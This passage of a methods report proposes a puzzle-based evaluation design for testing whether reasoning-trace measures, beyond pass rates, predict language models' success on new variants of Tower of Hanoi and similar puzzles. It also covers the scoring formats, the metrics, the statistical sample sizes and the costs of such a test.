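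Bohnet and colleagues' printed summary also shows how much detail a summary can leave out. In one Blocks World problem, the facts about which block sits on which are scattered through the prompt, and the summary lists the seven blocks above the target in the right order. The model may have looked them up one at a time, made mistakes and corrected them, or produced the whole list at once. A validator could confirm that the list is correct, but nobody outside Google could tell from the summary how the model arrived at it.

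## What evaluation design would test whether pass rates are enough?

The maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues come closest to testing whether pass rates are enough. Small models trained on correct traces and those trained on swapped traces had similar pass rates on both familiar mazes and unfamiliar depth-first mazes. The two versions of Qwen3 8B also had nearly equal pass rates on familiar mazes, but differed by 23 points on depth-first mazes. Pass rates on familiar mazes would therefore have predicted the depth-first result for the small models but not for Qwen3 8B.

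A proper test needs more models, more puzzles and a claim that could turn out to be false. A suitable claim is that once we know a model's pass rate, trace measures add nothing to predicting its success on new variants of the same puzzle. If P is the pass rate, V the trace measures and S success on a new variant, the claim is

Pr(S | P, V) = Pr(S | P).

A new variant keeps the rules but has a longer solution, a different starting position or different names.

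Most parts of the design below have precedents in published studies. The new parts are the prediction test, scattered starting positions for the Tower of Hanoi, a matching solvable puzzle for every unsolvable one, and two controls described later.

### What each explanation of failure predicts

A model can fail a large puzzle because small errors accumulate, it has no general procedure, it stops early, or the puzzle itself is faulty. These explanations predict different results when the same puzzle comes in several formats.

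| Explanation | Full move list | Next move from a correct position | Program | Algorithm supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated slips | Wrong moves turn up throughout the solution | Nearly always right, at any size | Correct | Little change |
| No general procedure | Wrong moves come early, mainly in larger or unfamiliar versions | Often wrong in the same versions | Fails on the same versions | Clear improvement, if the model can carry out the steps |
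| Choosing to stop early | Legal moves, then a stop or "and so on" | Nearly always right | Correct | Little change |
| Faulty instance | Every attempt by every model fails | No move leads to the goal | A correct search finds no solution | No change |

The formats work only when used together. Slips and early stopping give the same results in the last three columns, and only the move list distinguishes them. The hazard rate then shows whether slips become more frequent as the solution goes on.

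Some answers fit two rows. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark of generated reasoning problems, prints an answer by the small model Qwen3-4B to the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. The first 22 moves are correct, but move 23 puts disk 5 on top of disk 3. More invalid moves follow, and the puzzle is declared finished at line 63, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves. The simulator should classify such an answer by its first error, which here is the illegal move.

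Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues sorted failures in a similar way, putting each failed attempt in exactly one category. When models had to return a complete plan for a solvable task, 89% of the failed plans contained an action that was impossible at that point. Plans that were legal but missed the goal were much less common, so early stopping can explain only a few of these failures. These were older models, though, and the longest task needed only 63 actions.

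### Puzzles with known answers

Every solvable puzzle needs a stored solution that the simulator accepts, as in the benchmark by Mannem and colleagues. Showing that a puzzle is unsolvable takes more work, because a search has to visit every reachable position without finding the goal. Debnath and colleagues point out that a search that runs out of budget doesn't show whether the puzzle is solvable.

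Small edits can make a solvable task impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues removed the only truck from a city that was due to receive a package and, in another task, asked for a tower in which the blocks rest on each other in a circle. Models that had to give a complete answer at once recognised an unsolvable task only 22 times. Thirteen of those successes came from a single task, in which a robot can never pick up a ball because neither gripper is free. A test with only a few kinds of impossibility may therefore measure whether a model notices one obvious obstacle.

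The design includes puzzles that are unsolvable for many different reasons and pairs each with a solvable version that differs by one edit. The score is the share of unsolvable puzzles the model calls impossible, minus the share of solvable versions it calls impossible. A model that calls every puzzle impossible therefore scores zero.

The evaluation should vary solution length, search difficulty and naming separately. The standard Tower of Hanoi has only one puzzle per size. Scattering the disks across the pegs at the start gives thousands, and the length of the shortest solution is still easy to calculate. The calculation starts with the largest disk, whose target is the goal peg, and works down to the smallest. If disk k, counting from the smallest, is already on its target, it adds no moves, and the next smaller disk has the same target. Otherwise it adds 2ᵏ⁻¹ moves, and the next smaller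 disk's target becomes the third peg, the one that is neither disk k's current peg nor its target, because all the smaller disks must be there when disk k moves.

Suppose disk 3 is on the goal peg 2, disk 2 is on peg 0 and disk 1 is on peg 1. Disk 3 is already in place, so it adds no moves. Disk 2 is not on its target peg, so it adds 2 moves and makes peg 1 the target for disk 1. Disk 1 is already there, so the puzzle takes 2 moves.

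An eight-disk puzzle takes the full 255 moves only if each disk starts on one of the two pegs that aren't its target, which gives 2⁸ = 256 starting positions. Another 128 positions take exactly 127 moves, so the experimenter can change the solution length without changing the number of disks. The 255-move puzzles are only partly new, because once the largest disk has moved, the other seven form a single stack and the last 127 moves are the standard seven-disk solution.

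In River Crossing, the experimenter can vary the search while keeping the solution at 11 crossings by comparing three pairs with a two-person boat to five pairs with a three-person boat. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the number of people changes too. To test the effect of naming, the experimenter can rename the symbols in stages on the same puzzles, as Debnath and colleagues did, and should disguise them in at least two ways.

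A harder test changes a rule of the Tower of Hanoi. If disks can move only between neighbouring pegs, moving n disks from one end to the other takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks then take 242 moves, close to the 255 needed for the ordinary eight-disk puzzle. A model that relies on the standard sequence will break the new rule on its first or second move. Results on changed rules should be reported separately, because the claim concerns variants of the same puzzle.

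The evaluation has to cover many puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 21 logic puzzles of adjustable size, so a set of 24 is realistic. About a third of the rule sets should be written after the tested models' training has ended.

### Three ways to ask

The first format requires the full list of moves with the position after each one, as Pushkin and Abbé did. The prompt should forbid code, as the Hanoi prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* does, so that this format doesn't overlap with the third.

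The second format gives the model a position and asks only for the next move. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the model gets a Tower of Hanoi strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. In one published sample, the previous move had put disk 1 on peg 1. The model then misapplied the rules by listing two moves that take disk 2 from peg 1 as legal, although disk 1 was on top of disk 2 in the position it was given.

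*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the 8-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid. The prompt lists all the legal moves, so the model doesn't have to work out which moves are allowed and only has to pick one. Asking for the next move both with and without the list would show whether a model misapplies the rules or chooses badly among legal moves.

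The grader also needs a definition of a good move. In Checker Jumping, any move that keeps the goal reachable can count. In the Tower of Hanoi, every legal move keeps the goal reachable, so a good move must shorten the remaining solution. Only one move from any position does this, and there are usually three legal moves, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Most test positions should come from outside the standard solution, which a model may have memorised. With eight disks, that solution passes through only 256 of the 6,561 possible positions.

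The third format asks for a program. Scattered starting positions help here too, because the textbook Hanoi program assumes that all the disks begin in one stack. If a model reproduces that program from memory, the program will make illegal moves from most other positions. The grader should run each program on several sizes and starting positions.

Each puzzle also comes with and without an algorithm in the prompt. The algorithm should determine every move, unlike the one Shojaee and colleagues gave for Checker Jumping. For scattered disks it could read: "To bring disk k and all smaller disks to a target peg, check whether disk k is there. If so, bring the smaller disks to the same target. If not, bring them to the third peg, move disk k, and bring them to the target." A control prompt of the same length, with background about the puzzle but no method, would show whether the added length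 alone changes the result.

Token limits should be far above what a solution needs. Suppose a move and the resulting position take 40 tokens. An eight-disk answer of 255 moves then takes 10,200 tokens, and a full draft in the trace doubles that to 20,400. A limit of 100,000 is nearly five times that total. Even a generous limit can be too low, as it was on the long corridors in the study by Monti and colleagues. Attempts that hit the limit need their own category, and a pilot run can show whether the limit should be raised.

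### What to measure and how to report it

Published studies have used all of the individual scores.

| Score | What it measures | Example of earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of attempts with a complete, legal solution | Shojaee and colleagues |
| First-failure position | Where the first wrong or illegal move occurs | Shojaee and colleagues |
| Next-move accuracy | Share of good moves from positions known to be correct | Pushkin and Abbé |
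| Trace validity | Whether the steps in the trace follow the rules | Valmeekam and colleagues |
| Effect of altering the trace | Whether the answer changes as expected after an edit | Lanham and colleagues |
| Correct refusal | Whether the model recognises unsolvable puzzles | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues |

For reporting, Nwadike and colleagues provide a template with three levels of evidence. Level 0 gives only the final-answer scores and the conditions of the test, including the prompt format, temperature, number of attempts, token limit and tools. At level 1, the report also includes traces, but nobody has tested them. Level 2 requires a check of the steps, summarised in two numbers:

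- Step validity rate (SVR): the share of valid steps in each trace, averaged over all traces.
- Verified solution rate (VSR): the share of traces in which every step is valid.

If one ten-step trace is perfect and another has one bad step, SVR is 95% and VSR is 50%. The gap widens in longer traces because VSR falls with length, as the pass rate does. VSR is therefore comparable between models only when their traces have similar numbers of steps.

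Nwadike and colleagues also recommend two metrics. The intervention faithfulness rate (IFR) is the share of edits to a trace that have the expected effect on the answer, averaged over problems. The anytime score is the average accuracy over several token budgets, so models that find solutions with less text score higher.

In a puzzle, the simulator can calculate the expected effect of an edit exactly by finding the best next move from the false position. IFR alone would count a model that corrects the error as unfaithful, so the evaluator should record separately whether the model followed the edit, corrected it openly or ignored it. Cutting tests such as CIR can supplement the edits.

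### Two models that each solve 80 of 100

Suppose models A and B each try 100 puzzles once, and each trace has 100 checkable steps. Both solve 80. All of A's valid traces and all of B's come with correct answers, but A has 76 of them and B has 30. Each invalid trace has one bad step for A and two for B. All the figures are invented, and the template might look like this:

| Level | Measure | Model A | Model B |
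|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | Conditions | One attempt, 100,000 tokens, no tools | The same |
| 1 | Trace | Full text | Full text |
| 2 | SVR | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| 2 | VSR | 76% | 30% |
| Addition | IFR | 72% | 41% |
| Addition | Anytime score | 63% | 73% |

Among correct answers, 95% of A's traces are valid (95% interval 88% to 98%), compared with 38% of B's (28% to 48%), so the difference in validity isn't due to chance. The equal pass rates are less certain, because with 100 puzzles each, the true rates could differ by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

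Nobody can say yet whether B's invalid traces matter. B gets more answers right on small token budgets, so it may leave out steps it doesn't need. The next step is to give both models 100 new variants with longer solutions and different names.

| Possible later result | Solved by A | Solved by B | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores | 61 | 59 | The pass rate predicted the outcome, and the traces added nothing |
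| A far ahead | 68 | 31 | The traces gave a warning that the pass rate missed |
| B far ahead | 45 | 66 | The traces carried information, but valid traces went with worse performance |

The third result would count against the claim as much as the second, but it would also make it harder to use validity as a sign of good reasoning.

Two models can differ in many ways, so even the second result wouldn't show that validity caused the gap. Comparing puzzles within one model gives better evidence. Suppose B's 31 successes on new variants came from 21 of the 30 puzzles it had solved with a valid trace, 9 of the 50 it had solved with an invalid trace, and 1 of the 20 it had failed. Its success rate on new variants would then be 70% after a valid trace and 18% after an invalid one.

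Puzzle difficulty could still explain that gap, because easy puzzles are more likely to get valid traces and their variants are probably easy too. The experimenter should therefore run the model on each original puzzle several times and compare only puzzles with the same pass rate and solution length. If the gap disappears, valid traces only indicated which puzzles were easy.

### Testing the prediction

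With enough models, the analysis can add measures in stages. The first forecast uses only the pass rate and solution length. The second adds first-failure positions and next-move accuracy, which don't require a readable trace. The third adds trace validity, and the fourth adds the effect of edits. If the second forecast is as good as the fourth, evaluators can predict success from the simulator's records, and lacking access to traces would matter less for that purpose.

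A simple way to score a forecast is to average the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Improvements in this score look small even when they matter. For the second result in the table, forecasting 49.5% for both models gives 0.250, and forecasting each model's true rate would lower the score only to 0.216.

Noise in the pass rate can also make trace measures look more informative than they are. Ten attempts at a puzzle can easily miss the true rate by 15 percentage points, so almost any measure related to ability will improve the forecast by providing a second estimate of that ability. The control is to spend the same money on more attempts. If the extra attempts improve the forecast as much as the trace measures do, the trace measures add nothing that more attempts wouldn't.

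### How many puzzles, and how many attempts?

No successes in 25 attempts doesn't mean that a model can't solve a puzzle. The chance of 25 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁵, and a two-sided 95% interval includes every rate p for which that chance is at least 2.5%. The upper end is

1 − 0.025^(1/25) ≈ 13.7%.

The limit of about 11% mentioned earlier for the Apple study comes from a one-sided 5% test. With 100 failures in a row, the upper end of the two-sided interval falls to 3.6%.

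The textbook formula for a margin of error is useless when every attempt fails, because it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small samples. For 0 successes in 25 attempts, both intervals have an upper limit of about 13%. Their simulations show that with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contain the true value only 92.5% of the time.

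These calculations assume independent attempts. Twenty-five attempts at one puzzle meet that assumption only as evidence about that puzzle, so they can't show how the model would do on others of the same size. Using variants of one puzzle reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school mathematics problems generated from templates. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation between draws of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

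The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants per source and ρ measures how similar the results are within a source. Qiu's pilot estimate of ρ was 0.74, so with ten variants per template the design effect is 7.7, and 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. The simple formula even understated the increase in spread, because it ignored the fact that the draws came from a limited pool of templates.

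With the same ρ, 240 puzzle instances from 24 rule sets would give about as much information as 31 independent instances. The value for puzzles may be quite different. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04 for tasks from the same repository. A pilot study should estimate ρ for puzzles before anyone fixes the sample size. If it is high, adding rule sets will help much more than adding instances to existing ones.

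Qiu also reports an easy mistake in the first version of the analysis, which separated pilot and test templates within each difficulty level but not across levels. As a result, between 28 and 37 of the original questions behind the pilot also appeared in the test set. For the puzzles, a rule set and all its renamed, longer and scattered versions must stay together, either in the data used to fit the forecasts or in the data used to test them. All attempts by one model must stay together too.

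Small tests can also miss large effects. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared prompting methods on the same 40 solvable tasks. Because they made 20 comparisons, they used the Holm correction, which applies a stricter standard to limit false positives. To differ significantly from the baseline, a better method had to score at least 25 points higher, which meant solving ten tasks the baseline missed and failing none it solved. An increase in one model's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5% was therefore not statistically significant.

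The design has six scores, several formats and many puzzles, so some trace measure will seem to predict something by chance. The researchers should therefore choose one main comparison before collecting data. A natural choice is to compare forecasts made with and without trace validity, using rule sets and models that were not used to fit the forecasts. They should also state how large an improvement would count, which attempts they will exclude and how they will treat refusals.

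Debnath and colleagues set a useful example by fixing their standard before training their model for estimating difficulty. The model would count as adding value only if it beat the best simple method in every comparison by more than the variation between training runs. The model did not meet this standard, and they reported that. They later found a better setting but did not adopt it, because choosing it had required looking at the test data.

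### Costs and limits

The computing cost is moderate. With 240 puzzles, one model would need about 6,000 long attempts:

| Part | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Original puzzles, ten attempts each | 2,400 |
| Three new variants per puzzle, three attempts each | 2,160 |
| Unsolvable twins, two attempts each | 480 |
| Algorithm and control prompts, two attempts each | 960 |

At an average of 20,000 tokens per attempt, that is 120 million tokens per model. At $10 per million, GPT-4o's output price in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' cost estimates, each model would cost $1,200, and twelve would cost $14,400. Next-move questions, programs and edited traces would add to the cost. Writing 24 rule sets, their simulators and the parsers would probably cost much more in staff time.

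Hidden traces are a harder limit, because the third and fourth forecasts require the full text. Outsiders can ask the model to write the position after every move in its answer, but those positions may not match what the hidden trace contained. The full test therefore has to use models with open traces, and its result might not apply to models with hidden traces.

Free-text traces also need a parser, and parsers make mistakes. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* turns each trace into a graph of claims and the claims they rely on. The graphs still differ between models when nearly all the answers are correct, but that difference is useful only if the parser is equally accurate on each model's traces. Even move lists need some cleanup before they can be checked. Shojaee and colleagues' program removed comments and converted moves into the requested format first.

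Planting known errors in valid traces gives an estimate of how often the parser goes wrong. Suppose it flags 90% of invalid traces and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones. It flagged 4 of model A's 80 correct answers, the number expected if all 80 traces were valid. It flagged 50 of model B's 80, which implies that about 32% were valid instead of the measured 38%. The difference between the models remains, provided the parser's error rates are the same for both. If the parser handles B's writing style badly, parser errors could account for the whole difference, so the parser needs a separate audit for each model.

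Models may also recognise a puzzle despite the disguise. Nwadike and colleagues recommend that benchmarks release a generator and keep some of its random seeds secret, so that new instances are always available. This protects the answers, but developers can still train on the published rules. Later tests would therefore need new rule sets, because a rule set is unfamiliar only the first time it is used.

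The result would also be weak evidence about tasks without fixed rules. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles are a narrow part of reasoning, and that perfect step-by-step checking may be impossible in less structured areas. In a legal argument or a business plan, people can disagree about whether a step is valid, and there may be no agreed way to make a new variant of the task. Trace measures could predict success on all 24 puzzles but not on tasks like these, or on these tasks but not on the puzzles.
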